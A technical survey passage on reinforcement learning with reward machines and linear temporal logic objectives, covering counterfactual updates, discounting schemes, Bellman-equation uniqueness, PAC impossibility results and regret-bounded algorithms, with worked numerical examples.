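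The clearest comparison comes from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot with six joints. In the first task, the robot runs back and forth between two points as often as it can in 1,000 steps. Averaged over 20 runs, CRM completed nine laps by the end of training and HRM about six. The robot trained with CRM slowed down before each turning point, while the one trained with HRM ran at full speed to the point and overshot it, for the same reason that the coffee option picks the near machine.

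HRM did better than CRM on the second task, in which the robot runs in one direction past four markers to a fifth. HRM reached the end in fewer than 90 steps. Some CRM runs finished in 120, but CRM was unreliable. Toro Icarte and colleagues designed this task to favour HRM. Running fast to each marker is close to the best way to reach the last one, so optimising each stage separately loses little performance. Because the robot passes the markers in order, CRM also has no useful steps to reuse. The bonus at each marker gives HRM a signal long before the final reward.

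These curves measure steps in the environment and leave out computing time. CRM updates every machine state after each step, and HRM updates every option. On the ten Minecraft-like tasks, training took 1.3 minutes with product learning, 49 with CRM and 62 with HRM. In a fast simulator, the extra computing time can cancel much of the benefit of needing fewer steps. But product learning's faster computation doesn't help if it never finds a reward. In the first HalfCheetah task, it was still no better than random after 30 million steps and more than three days of computing.

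### Shaping rewards from the machine

A reward machine can also supply the potentials for reward shaping. Camacho and colleagues treat the machine as a small MDP in which the agent can choose the next event. They calculate the value of each machine state and use its negative as the potential. In the coffee task with γ = 0.9, the potential is −0.9 before the agent has coffee, −1 while it has coffee and 0 when the task ends.

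The robot then gets 0.09 for each uneventful step without coffee and 0.1 for each one with it. It also gets 0.9 for breaking a decoration before it has coffee. The optimal policy doesn't change, because wandering forever without coffee is also worth 0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9, and delivering coffee on the nth step is worth more, 0.9 + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹. But a learner whose table starts at zero may at first favor breaking decorations, since it gets the 0.9 in a single step.

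In Camacho and colleagues' experiments, with 30 runs in each domain, shaping made QRM learn considerably faster in the office and Minecraft-like grid domains but didn't help in water world. In the 2020 experiments, shaping likewise helped CRM in discrete domains but not in continuous ones. Shaping made HRM worse in the office domain, and Toro Icarte and colleagues were not certain why.

### Rewriting the formula as the task progresses

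QRM grew out of a method that uses no reward machine. In *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) use progression, which rewrites the task's LTL formula after each step so that it describes only what the agent still has to do. For example, F (wood ∧ F factory) becomes F factory once the agent has collected wood. The remaining formula serves as the agent's memory, as the machine state does in QRM.

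LPOPL, the algorithm of Toro Icarte and colleagues, first lists every formula that could remain to be satisfied at some point during any of the tasks. It gives each formula its own Q-function and updates all of them after every step. Two tasks that both end at the factory share the Q-function for F factory ("eventually reach the factory"). In the worst case, the number of remaining formulas grows exponentially with the length of the original formula, but Toro Icarte and colleagues did not see this in practice. With tabular Q-functions, LPOPL converges to an optimal policy for every task.

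The tests covered ten tasks in Minecraft-like grids, with three runs of 100,000 steps on each map. Five maps were random, and five were "adversarial", chosen from 1,000 random maps because solving each stage separately worked especially badly on them. LPOPL converged to the best policies on both sets. The better of the two hierarchical methods improved about as fast at first but settled on worse policies, and the gap was widest on the adversarial maps. Because those maps were chosen to expose the flaw, the random maps give a better idea of how much it usually hurts performance. All the methods used neural networks, so the proof for tabular learning doesn't cover these results.

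A second experiment shows that the formula can cost more than it needs to. The original tasks put every step in a fixed order, even where the order did not matter. To make a bridge, an agent needs wood and iron before it goes to the factory, but it can collect them in either order:

F (wood ∧ F factory) ∧ F (iron ∧ F factory)

Removing the unnecessary orderings raised the best achievable reward by 8%. An agent that followed the stricter formulas perfectly would have missed this improvement. In a third experiment, the agent also had to be in a shelter at night, and LPOPL again did best.

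### Learned machines and noisy labels

The convergence proofs for QRM and CRM assume that the machine and its labels are correct, but a real robot's sensor readings can be wrong. In 2020, Toro Icarte and colleagues listed noisy labels as an open problem because it is unclear which state the machine should move to after an unreliable detection.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) handles noisy detection by tracking a probability for each machine state. In the paper's coffee example, a robot steps onto the coffee cell and its detector gives a 65% chance that there is coffee. The robot then assigns a probability of 65% to the state "has coffee" and 35% to "no coffee", and its policy takes these probabilities as input. The reward is the increase in the probability of having succeeded, minus the increase in the probability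 of having failed.

Prob-IRM also learns the machine. It looks for a simple set of rules that explains most of the recorded episodes, with a penalty for each unexplained example, so it doesn't have to fit every sensor error. At the end of an episode, it compares the probabilities with what actually happened. If the average error is too high, it learns a new machine and restarts policy training from scratch. The method needs a reliable signal of whether the episode ended in success or failure, even though the other labels are noisy. Across grids and continuous environments, Prob-IRM performed about as well as methods with a hand-written machine and better than a recurrent neural network, which has to learn what to remember.

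The probabilities are only as reliable as the detector. If the detector gave a 10% chance of coffee at each of ten successive steps, the update rule would raise the probability of "has coffee" to about 65%. That is reasonable if the ten readings are independent, but wrong if a single brown mug on a desk caused all of them.

Rewards can also be noisy. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes machines that output a random reward from a range. If the possible rewards satisfy an assumption and the agent keeps exploring at random, the learned machine converges to one with the same expected rewards as the true machine, and the policy converges to an optimal one.

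Inferring the reward machine from behaviour alone is harder still. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) considers a learner that sees how an agent moves but not its rewards, labels or machine states. Several reward machines can make the same policy optimal in a given environment, so observing that policy there doesn't always reveal which one is right. For example, if the only corridor to the office passes the coffee machine, a robot that has to fetch coffee first and a robot that only has to reach the office would behave identically. A robot trained on the wrong reward machine might then fail to fetch coffee in a building with a second corridor.

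## Discounted rewards that prefer an early gamble to a late certainty

Even with a sound formula and reliable labels, the discount factor can make a learner settle on the wrong policy. In a made-up example, a robot has to get through a door, and the specification is F goal. The robot can force the lock, which opens the door immediately with probability 0.9 and otherwise jams it permanently. It can also use a faulty remote control as many times as it likes, and each press opens the door with probability p = 0.01.

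The reward is 1 for getting through. Forcing the lock is worth 0.9. The remote control is worth

p + p(1 − p)γ + p(1 − p)²γ² + … = p / (1 − γ(1 − p))

With γ = 0.99, the remote control's expected discounted reward is about 0.50, because it takes 100 presses on average to work. Q-learning therefore converges to forcing the lock, which satisfies the specification with probability 0.9, even though using the remote control would satisfy it with probability 1.

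The order reverses only when γ exceeds about 0.9989. For other values of p, it reverses only when 1 − γ is less than about p/9. The table gives the value of the remote control, which the learner chooses only if that value exceeds 0.9.

| Chance per press | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9999 | γ = 0.99999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
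| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

Every column fails for a small enough p, and the designer doesn't know p.

### No discounted reward works in every environment

A more sophisticated discounted reward wouldn't solve this problem. Alur and colleagues prove that for some formulas, including F goal, whatever reward machine and discount factor the designer picks, some transition probabilities make a policy optimal for the reward but not for the formula.

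Their environment resembles the door. A direct action usually reaches the goal but may end in a dead end. A patient action leads to a waiting state, which the agent leaves for the goal with some probability at each step. The proof assumes that a sound reward machine exists and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose first that the direct action always reaches the goal and the agent can never leave the waiting state. Only the direct action satisfies the formula, so it must earn more reward, by some margin ε.
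2. Because of discounting, there is a step t after which all remaining rewards together are worth at most ε/2.
3. Now let the agent leave the waiting state with a probability so small that it almost certainly stays there for the first t steps. The expected reward for the patient action barely changes, but the agent is now certain to reach the goal eventually.
4. Finally, let the direct action fail very rarely. It still earns more than the patient action, but its satisfaction probability is now below 1.

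The argument doesn't require the reward machine to have finitely many states, so it covers any discounted reward that depends on the history. A small change to the proof gives the same result for safety requirements such as G ¬hazard.

The designer fixes the reward and the discount factor before the probabilities are chosen, and this order matters. If the designer knew p for the remote control, they could easily find a high enough γ.

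Long-run average rewards avoid this problem for simple formulas. For F goal, Alur and colleagues define a machine that gives a reward of 0 until the agent reaches the goal and 1 at every step afterwards. The average reward then equals the satisfaction probability, which is 0.9 for forcing the lock and 1 for the remote control. For safety, the machine gives 1 at every step until a violation and 0 afterwards.

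This approach fails for "infinitely often". Alur and colleagues prove that no single machine that reads only the labels can translate G F b into average rewards for every environment. Suppose a machine remembers each visit to b for 100 steps and gives a reward of 1 on each of those steps. A policy that is certain to visit b once every 10,000 steps averages 0.01. A gamble with a 0.9 chance of visiting b at every step and a 0.1 chance of never visiting it averages 0.9. A longer memory doesn't solve this, because the visits can be even rarer. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* gives an average-reward translation that avoids the problem by using a machine that also reads the environment's states and transitions.

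### Separate discounts for progress and for waiting

With an ordinary discounted reward, raising γ can make a policy worse. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, use almost the same counterexample as Hahn and colleagues' second, with a gamble that succeeds with probability α. With a reward of 1 per accepting visit, the safe action has value 1/(1 − γ²) and the gamble has value α/(1 − γ).

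Voloshin and colleagues write that for any α between 0.5 and 1 the agent gambles whatever the value of γ. But under their formula, the gamble has the higher discounted return only when γ exceeds 1/α − 1. For α = 0.6, the agent makes the right choice as long as γ is below 2/3. The door example needs a γ above 0.9989, so no single discount factor works for both.

Bozkurt and colleagues therefore use two, with γ_B smaller than γ and both below 1:

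- in an accepting state of the product, the reward is 1 − γ_B and the discount factor is γ_B;
- in any other state, the reward is 0 and the discount factor is γ.

A run that stays in accepting states forever earns (1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1. All values lie between 0 and 1, and a designer can read them as estimates of the satisfaction probability.

These estimates contain two errors that pull in opposite directions. A γ below 1 makes slow success look worse than it is. A run that is in an accepting state once every m steps has the value

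(1 − γ_B) / (1 − γ_B · γᵐ⁻¹)

With the values Bozkurt and colleagues used in their experiments, γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, a run that visits an accepting state every m steps has a return of about 0.99 for m = 10 but only 0.50 for m = 1,000, although both runs satisfy the formula. Setting γ_B below 1 also raises the return of failed runs, which get partial credit as in LCRL, here up to 18% after twenty accepting visits.

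Bozkurt and colleagues prove that every policy's value approaches its satisfaction probability as γ approaches 1, provided that γ_B also approaches 1 and

(1 − γ) / (1 − γ_B) → 0

So γ has to approach 1 much faster than γ_B. If 1 − γ were always a tenth of 1 − γ_B, a run with an accepting visit every 11 steps would have a value of about one half, however close both factors came to 1. Setting 1 − γ equal to (1 − γ_B)² meets the condition.

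The policy with the highest value is therefore correct when γ is above some threshold. In the door example, only γ applies before the robot gets through, so the threshold is again 0.9989, and at γ = 0.99999 the remote control has a value of 0.999. As with ζ in the sink method, the threshold depends on unknown transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues show that the two methods are closely related. A designer can replace γ_B with γ if the agent also falls into a sink with probability 1 − γ_B/γ after each accepting state and the rewards are rescaled to match.

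In Bozkurt and colleagues' first experiment, a robot had to reach and stay in a safe region of a 20-cell grid without entering an unsafe cell. It moved as intended 80% of the time and slipped sideways otherwise. The shortest route to the safe region carried a 20% risk of entering an unsafe cell. After 100,000 episodes, the learned policy took a longer route that was certain to avoid unsafe cells. The product MDP had only 80 states, but training could take up to 10 million steps.

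In the second experiment, a robot had to keep checking on a baby, keep returning to its charger, and alert an adult whenever it woke the baby. The automaton had 47 states and the product had 940. Bozkurt and colleagues show the learned routes for the four automaton states the robot visited most, but they do not report the policy's exact satisfaction probability.

### Eventual discounting

Voloshin and colleagues simplify the scheme with eventual discounting, which sets the discount factor to 1 outside accepting states. The rewards for successive visits to accepting states are then 1, γ, γ² and so on, like the shrinking rewards that Hahn and colleagues tested.

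In the door example, using the remote control is now optimal. If the rewards are scaled so that a successful run earns 1 in total, the remote control is worth 1 and forcing the lock is worth 0.9, for every γ and every p. In the other example, the safe action is worth 1 and the gamble is worth α.

The remaining error comes from runs that fail after making progress. Voloshin and colleagues bound it for a given γ, where Bozkurt and colleagues had described only what happens in the limit. The satisfaction probability of the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most

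2 · ln(1/γ) · O

Each policy has an average number of accepting visits in its failed runs, and O is the largest of these averages. If O is 5, the shortfall is at most about 0.10 with γ = 0.99 and 0.01 with γ = 0.999.

But O can be very large. Suppose a robot must patrol forever and can choose between two routes. On the first, it has a 10% chance of falling before it completes a lap, but if it completes that lap, it never falls. On the second, it has a 0.1% chance of falling after every lap, so it is certain to fall eventually. With γ = 0.99, the scaled values are 0.900 for the first route and 0.910 for the second, so the agent learns the second route, which has a satisfaction probability of 0. Here the early gamble is correct, and the late failure misleads the learner. Since O is 1,000 on the second route, the bound at γ = 0.99 is about 20, which is too large to constrain a probability. At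 γ = 0.999, the value of the second route drops to 0.50 and the agent chooses correctly.

With finitely many states and actions, only finitely many deterministic policies matter, so O is finite. In continuous environments it can be infinite. Voloshin and colleagues argue that computers have finite precision and so can represent only finitely many policies, but O could still be extremely large. They also argue that a bad policy that gets past the bound would be hard to tell from a good one. How reassuring this is depends on the job. For example, a robot on the second route completes about 1,000 laps on average before it falls, which may be longer than anyone plans to use it.

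Accepting visits are rare early in training, so Voloshin and colleagues added counterfactual updates like those of CRM, treating the automaton's guesses as extra actions. They also adapted these updates to policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and need whole imagined runs with consistent automaton states rather than separate steps.

The imagined experience sped up learning on two grids and in a continuous plane, but not in a driving simulator. The runs with and without it both used eventual discounting, so the results don't show whether eventual discounting works better than other reward schemes. In the continuous tasks, Voloshin and colleagues judged success from the final trajectories because they had no way to calculate the satisfaction probability.

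### Counting the accepting visits

Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, writes that methods with proofs of correctness are impractical because users don't know how to set the parameters the proofs depend on and because the methods need too many samples. An earlier algorithm by Shao and Kwiatkowska, in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, addresses both problems.

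Their product includes a counter of the accepting visits so far, capped at K. The reward for an accepting visit can depend on the counter, up to a bound U. After a visit that earns r, the discount factor is 1 − r, and at all other steps it is γ. If the reward is always U, this is Bozkurt and colleagues' scheme with γ_B = 1 − U.

In the experiments, the reward grows in proportion to the counter, so it is small for early visits. This is useful when a few accepting states are easy to find but do not lead to success. With U = 0.1 and K = 10, a run that makes nine accepting visits before failing gets about a third of the credit that a successful run gets. With a constant reward of 0.1, it would get 61%.

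Shao and Kwiatkowska prove that suitable values of U and γ exist for every finite environment. U has to be close enough to 0 and γ close enough to 1. They go further than earlier work by proposing actual values:

U = 1 / C and γ = 1 − 1 / (C · N + D)

C is the expected number of accepting visits before a run gets stuck in a region without any. D is the expected number of non-accepting states before a run settles in a region where it succeeds, and N is the expected number of steps between accepting visits there. For one of the test grids, with C and D at most 10 and N = 1, this gives U = 0.1 and γ = 0.95.

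These values are a useful starting point, but they don't guarantee a correct policy. Suppose one action leads through ten accepting states to a dead end, while another leads to permanent success with probability 0.6. Then C is 10, so U is 0.1. With a constant reward of 0.1, the first action is worth 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65 and the second at most 0.6, so the learner chooses the action that is certain to fail. With the growing reward, it would choose correctly here, but not if the second action succeeded only 30% of the time. A safe U also depends on how close the competing satisfaction probabilities are.

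For designers who can't calculate C and D, Shao and Kwiatkowska suggest replacing both with the number of states divided by the smallest transition probability, which can be far too low. For example, an agent might need ten moves in a row to succeed, each with a 50% chance, and return to the start after any failure. It would take 2,046 steps on average, but the suggested value for these 11 states is 22.

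Shao and Kwiatkowska ran table-based Q-learning with U = 0.1 and γ = 0.99 on three environments, repeated each experiment 100 times, and calculated the exact satisfaction probabilities with PRISM. The clearest difference came from an 8×8 frozen lake, where the agent moves in its chosen direction only a third of the time and slips sideways otherwise. The agent had to keep returning to one of two camps without falling into a hole. Versions with counterfactual updates found the optimal policy after about 150,000 steps, while the methods of Bozkurt, Hahn, Hasanbeig and their colleagues had barely begun to converge after 1.2 million steps.

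Most of that gain came from the counterfactual updates, since a version without the counter converged about as quickly. The counter helped more on a grid with misleading accepting states and in an office with icy floors. In the office, learning converged after 97 seconds of computing time with the counter alone, 70 with counterfactual updates alone and 28 with both.

The settings used on the lake led to the optimal policy even though they were much less extreme than the suggested limits, which would be U ≈ 0.005 and γ ≈ 0.99992 even if the designer counted only the 64 cells. Shao and Kwiatkowska could confirm that the policy was optimal only because PRISM had the full model of the lake. On the grid with misleading accepting states, raising U to 0.5 or lowering γ to 0.9 stopped the algorithm from finding the optimal policy, but U = 0.01 or γ = 0.995 did not.

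### What a discount factor near 1 costs

The safe response to an unknown threshold is to set γ very close to 1, but learning then corrects errors more slowly. Suppose the Q-table's initial value is too high for a dead end where the agent stays forever without reward. Each update multiplies that value by 1 − α(1 − γ). With a step size of α = 0.1, halving the value takes about 690 updates at γ = 0.99 and about 690,000 at γ = 0.99999. Until the value has fallen far enough, the greedy policy may lead to the dead end.

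A γ only just above the threshold has a different drawback, which is that the two actions are hard to rank because their values are so close. At γ = 0.999, the remote control is worth 0.910 and forcing the lock 0.900. The robot would need about 3,600 attempts at the lock to estimate the second value with a standard error of 0.005. At γ = 0.99999, the gap is ten times as wide, so rough estimates are enough to rank the actions, but errors in the estimated values take much longer to correct.

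### Several solutions when one discount equals 1

Setting γ to exactly 1 outside accepting states, as eventual discounting does, removes the threshold for γ but can give the Bellman equation, which Q-learning solves, infinitely many solutions. Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024) show this in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*. The equation has exactly one solution when every discount factor is below 1.

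Their example has three states. From the start, one action leads to an accepting state and the other to a non-accepting state, and the agent stays forever in whichever it reaches. The equations for these two states are

V(accepting) = 1 − γ_B + γ_B · V(accepting)

V(non-accepting) = V(non-accepting)

The first equation has the single solution 1. The second holds for any number, although the true value is 0 because the agent never earns anything there. If a program settles on 2 for that value, the greedy policy goes to the non-accepting state and is certain to fail. The multiplier 1 − α(1 − γ) from the dead end above is now 1, so a wrong value never shrinks. Bozkurt and colleagues warned of this in their original paper and kept γ below 1, but several later papers allowed γ = 1, including those on eventual discounting and the counter.

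Xuan and colleagues also give a condition that restores a unique solution for a fixed policy. If a group of states contains no accepting state, and an agent following the policy never leaves the group once inside, then every state in the group must have value 0. With this condition, the only solution is the policy's true expected reward.

A learner doesn't know in advance which states belong to these groups, but it can start with all values at 0. The groups contain no rewards, so their values stay at 0 during updates. Xuan and Wang (2024), in *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward*, prove that repeated updates from this start converge to the true values of a fixed policy when the transition probabilities are known. A single update may not reduce the largest error, since most states have no discount. But from every state outside these groups, the agent has some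 chance of reaching an accepting state or getting stuck in one of the groups, so enough updates always reduce that error.

The guaranteed rate can be very slow. If n is the number of non-accepting states outside these groups and ε is the smallest non-zero transition probability, every n + 1 updates multiply the largest error by at most

1 − (1 − γ_B) · εⁿ

With n = 10, ε = 0.5 and γ_B = 0.99, this formula guarantees a 99% reduction in the error only after about 5 million updates of the whole table. The formula describes the worst case, and convergence is usually faster. Even so, in Xuan and Wang's three-state example, where nothing is random, the error shrinks by 1% every two updates after the first three, so a 99% reduction takes about 900 updates.

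Xuan and Wang leave Q-learning as future work because its policy changes during training. A state that the agent used to leave can become one where it stays forever, and by then its value may no longer be 0. Suppose waiting keeps the agent in the same state, while moving on succeeds half the time and otherwise fails permanently. After a few lucky attempts, the estimated value of both actions may be 0.8. Further attempts lower the estimate for moving on to 0.5, but the estimate for waiting stays at 0.8. Hahn and colleagues' tests of reward schemes showed the same kind of lasting overestimate. The greedy policy then waits forever and never satisfies the formula, even though all the estimates started at 0.

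## Rare transitions: why finite data cannot guarantee a correct policy

The thresholds for γ in the last section depend on transition probabilities that the learner doesn't know. It can estimate them from experience, but Yang and colleagues prove that no fixed amount of experience is enough if some transitions can be arbitrarily rare. Their result holds for every reward scheme and every learning algorithm.

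Under the standard definition of a PAC guarantee, the designer chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must return a policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the best. The number of samples may grow polynomially with the number of states, the number of actions, 1/ε and 1/δ. It cannot depend on the transition probabilities, because the designer must set the number of samples without knowing them.

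### Two environments that produce the same data

The proof uses a pair of environments. In both, the agent starts in a state g with two actions, a₁ and a₂. In the first environment, a₁ leads to the goal h with probability p, and a₂ leads to a dead end q with probability p. The second environment swaps the two actions. With probability 1 − p, the agent stays in g and can try again. It can never leave h or q. The specification is F h, meaning that the agent must eventually reach h.

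An agent that keeps taking the right action reaches h with certainty, and one that keeps taking the wrong action reaches q with certainty. A single exit from g tells the agent which action is right, but until then the two environments produce identical data. A lower bound on the number of samples N follows in four steps:

1. Every policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two environments add up to 1. The agent leaves g eventually, and the action it takes at that moment leads to h in one environment and to q in the other.
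2. If ε is below 1/2, no policy can therefore be within ε of the best in both environments.
3. A learner that has seen no exit chooses its policy in the same way in both. In at least one of them, it chooses wrongly at least half the time.
4. The chance of seeing no exit in N samples is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. The learner's chance of failure in that environment is at least half of this, and it may not exceed δ.

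Solving for N gives

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

With δ = 0.1, the learner needs at least 16 samples for p = 0.1, about 1,600 for p = 0.001 and about 1.6 million for p = 0.000001. For any N the designer picks, N samples are too few if p is small enough. Better exploration doesn't help, because the proof already assumes the learner can sample any action in any state any number of times.

A PAC guarantee for discounted rewards is still possible when exits are rare. With γ = 0.99, p = 0.000001 and a reward of 1 for reaching h, the right action has a discounted value of about 0.0001 and the wrong action has a value of 0. A learner that picks the wrong action is therefore within 0.0001 of the best discounted value, but it satisfies the specification with probability 0 instead of 1.

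### Formulas that a fixed number of steps can settle

Yang and colleagues' main theorem is that an LTL formula has a PAC guarantee in all environments if and only if it is finitary. A formula is finitary if, for some fixed H, the first H steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies it. "Reach the goal within 100 steps" is finitary, but F goal, G ¬hazard, F (a ∧ F b) and G F a are not.

For a finitary formula, the learner can track progress with an automaton, receive a reward of 1 for satisfying the formula, and use an existing PAC algorithm for tasks with a fixed number of steps, H. The number of samples needed grows with up to the fourth power of H. The formula can also be long, since "a holds for 100 steps" takes 100 terms in plain LTL.

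For every other formula, Yang and colleagues show that there is an infinite run that could, after any finite number of steps, still continue in a way that changes whether the formula is satisfied. They then label a pair of environments so that satisfying the formula amounts to reaching h. For G ¬hazard, they label g and h as safe and q as a hazard. An agent that has so far stayed in g has no data showing which action will eventually lead to the hazard.

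In 2021, Alur and colleagues independently proved a weaker result, that no PAC algorithm exists for safety requirements as a class. One requirement that is not PAC-learnable is enough to prove this, whereas Yang and colleagues' theorem applies to each non-finitary formula.

### Fifteen learning methods on the paired environments

The bound is a minimum, and practical methods may need more samples. Yang and colleagues tested 15 methods, pairing each of five reward schemes with Q-learning and two related algorithms. The schemes included those of Sadigh, Hahn, Bozkurt and their colleagues. Yang's team lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001 in five settings and gave the learners between 10 and 100,000 samples. A run succeeded if the learned policy's satisfaction probability was within 0.1 of the best.

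For each p, the success rate rose from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve as the number of samples grew. The learner needed more samples before the curve rose when p was smaller. Yang and colleagues describe this growth as exponential, but they lowered p by a constant factor each time, so growth proportional to 1/p, as their lower bound predicts, would also multiply the number of samples at every setting. Results were similar in a grid with traps, where the agent's moves often fail.

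All of the methods could learn the right action within 100,000 samples, and Yang and colleagues chose learning rates that made this possible. The tests therefore don't show that the methods work badly. But a user who doesn't know p can't tell which curve applies. At p = 0.001, a learner has a 90% chance of seeing no exit in its first 100 samples. If it sees none, its Q-table stays at its starting values and looks as stable as one that has converged. At p = 0.000001, the chance of seeing no exit is still 90% after 100,000 samples.

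### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

A guarantee becomes possible again if the designer knows a positive lower bound on p_min, the smallest non-zero transition probability in the environment. The chance of missing a given possible outcome in n tries of an action is at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. With p_min = 0.001, about 4,600 tries reduce this chance to 1%. After enough tries of every action, the learner has, with high confidence, observed every possible transition, and can compute which regions of the product allow a run to stay forever and satisfy the formula. It then only has to estimate the probability of reaching those regions.

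Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024) note in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications* that one algorithm of this kind also needs a simulator that can start in any state, which is often impractical. The bound may also be hard to find. A designer can work it out from the rules of a board game, but not by inspecting a gearbox. If the gearbox jams once in 100,000 moves and the designer assumes p_min = 0.001, the learner will probably see no jam in 4,600 tries and conclude that the gearbox never jams.

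Other algorithms instead require a time as input, such as the mixing time, which is roughly how long a policy takes to show its long-run average performance. In the paired environments, this time is on the order of 1/p, so a designer who knew it could estimate how rare the exits are.

Without such knowledge, the designer can settle for a best-effort bound. Yang and colleagues cite an algorithm by Ashok and colleagues that runs for a given time and then returns a policy and a value of ε. If that value is 1, as it can be, the bound gives no guarantee about the policy.

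The formula determines how useful a best-effort bound can become. If a policy reaches the goal in 1,000 out of 1,000 trials, its satisfaction probability for F goal is almost certainly above 0.99, however small p_min is. Trials can't provide the same assurance for G ¬hazard because each trial is finite and the requirement covers infinitely many steps. A million steps without reaching the hazard are compatible with a risk of one in ten million per step, and a policy that runs that risk at every step is certain to fail eventually.

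The designer can also put a deadline in the formula. With p = 0.000001, the best policy for "reach h within 1,000 steps" succeeds with probability 0.001, so for ε = 0.01 both actions count as nearly optimal. Finite data can then guarantee a nearly optimal policy, because the rare exit hardly affects the chance of meeting the deadline. If the real task has no deadline, the learned policy may still be the one that never succeeds.

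The remaining option is to drop the limit on samples and require only that the learner become correct eventually.

### Average rewards and a shrinking tolerance

The algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* achieves this for all LTL formulas, using the average-reward machine mentioned earlier.

Suppose first that the learner knows which transitions are possible. An agent can stay in an accepting end component, a region where it can satisfy the formula forever, without satisfying the formula. For example, if it has to visit b again and again and can move freely between b and another room, both rooms belong to the region. A reward of 1 for every step in the region would therefore give the full reward to an agent that stays in the other room. To prevent this, Le and colleagues select one action for each state in such a region, so that an agent that follows these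 actions satisfies the formula. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent follows the selected actions and 0 forever once it deviates.

When the learner doesn't know the transitions, the machine records every one the agent has encountered and repeats the selection when a new one appears, which gives an agent that has deviated another chance. This record makes the machine very large, since 20 possible transitions in the product allow over a million different records. But with this machine, a policy within ε of the best average reward is also within ε of the best satisfaction probability.

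Learning then proceeds in rounds. In round k, the program runs an existing PAC algorithm for discounted rewards with

γ = 1 − 1/k, ε = 1/k and δ = 1/k²

The values of δ add up to about 1.64, so the PAC algorithm fails in at most about 1.64 rounds on average, and with probability 1 it fails only finitely often. Once γ is close enough to 1 and ε is close enough to 0, every round that succeeds returns a policy with the best average reward. So with probability 1, there is a round after which every policy the algorithm returns is correct.

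This round can come late. If the agent in the paired environments earns 1 for each step in h and p = 10⁻⁶, the right action's discounted reward is smaller than the tolerance until about round 100, so the PAC algorithm may return the wrong action until then. With p = 10⁻⁹, the same is true until about round 1,000. Le and colleagues did not implement the algorithm, and they give no bound on the number of samples because the impossibility result rules one out.

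### Bounding the average shortfall

Majumdar and colleagues do give a bound that applies during learning, but they assume that the designer knows a lower bound on p_min. They measure regret, the total shortfall in satisfaction probability over K episodes:

R(K) = (v* − v₁) + (v* − v₂) + … + (v* − v_K)

Here v* is the best satisfaction probability, and v_k is the satisfaction probability of the policy in episode k. A learner is regret-free if the average shortfall R(K)/K tends to 0. Majumdar and colleagues prove that, at a confidence level the designer chooses, their algorithm's regret grows roughly like √K, so the average shortfall shrinks roughly like 1/√K.

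The algorithm works as follows:

1. It uses the bound on p_min to learn which transitions exist, and marks the regions of the product where a run can end up as accepting or not. The task is now to reach an accepting region and avoid the others.
2. Before each episode, it calculates a range of plausible values for every transition probability from the data so far.
3. It finds the policy that would be best if these probabilities were as favourable as the ranges allow. Actions that the agent has rarely tried have wide ranges, so they look promising and the agent tries them.
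4. The agent follows this policy until it reaches an accepting region or a deadline passes, and restarts whenever it enters a bad region.

The marking rule in the first step is too strict as Majumdar and colleagues write it. For example, suppose the formula is F G a and the agent can move freely between two rooms, with a true in only one of them. The two rooms form one region, which the rule rejects because it includes the room where a is false. But an agent that stays in the room where a is true satisfies the formula. To be correct for all of LTL, the algorithm would also have to search for smaller accepting regions inside the ones it rejects, as model checkers do.

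A designer can stop training once the bound on the average shortfall is small enough. This may take a very long time because the bound is loose. With 10 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.1, the bound's first term alone takes about 500 million episodes to fall to an average of 0.1, even if every episode lasted only one step. The algorithm can do much better than its bound. In a test on a grid, it converged in fewer episodes than a PAC algorithm for LTL.

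A small average shortfall also doesn't mean that the latest policy is good. Suppose a learner uses a useless policy in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and an optimal one in all others. After a million episodes, it has used the useless policy 1,000 times, so its average shortfall is at most 0.001, but it will keep returning to that policy forever. A designer who wants a single policy can pick one of the past episodes at random and use its policy, whose expected shortfall equals the average.

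### Guessing the smallest transition probability

Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, remove the need to know p_min by guessing ever smaller values for it. Their algorithm learns to reach a target, which is enough in principle because other LTL requirements reduce to reaching an accepting end component. In stage k it uses

p_k = ε_k = δ_k = 1/2ᵏ

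where p_k is the guess for p_min. Each stage has four steps:

1. The agent runs N_k episodes. It mostly takes the actions that looked best in the previous stage, but sometimes acts at random, and the program counts the outcomes.
2. The program looks for groups of states in which the agent can apparently stay forever. If the agent has tried the relevant actions so often that an exit with probability p_k would almost certainly have appeared, the program merges the group into one state.
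3. The program calculates a lower and an upper bound on the probability of reaching the target. It uses cautious estimates of the transition probabilities, and counts the leftover probability as failure for the lower bound and as success for the upper one.
4. It returns a policy that takes the actions with the highest upper bounds.

Without the merging, the upper bounds in a group of waiting states could all stay at 1 because each is computed from the others, just as wrong values persist in Q-learning without a discount.

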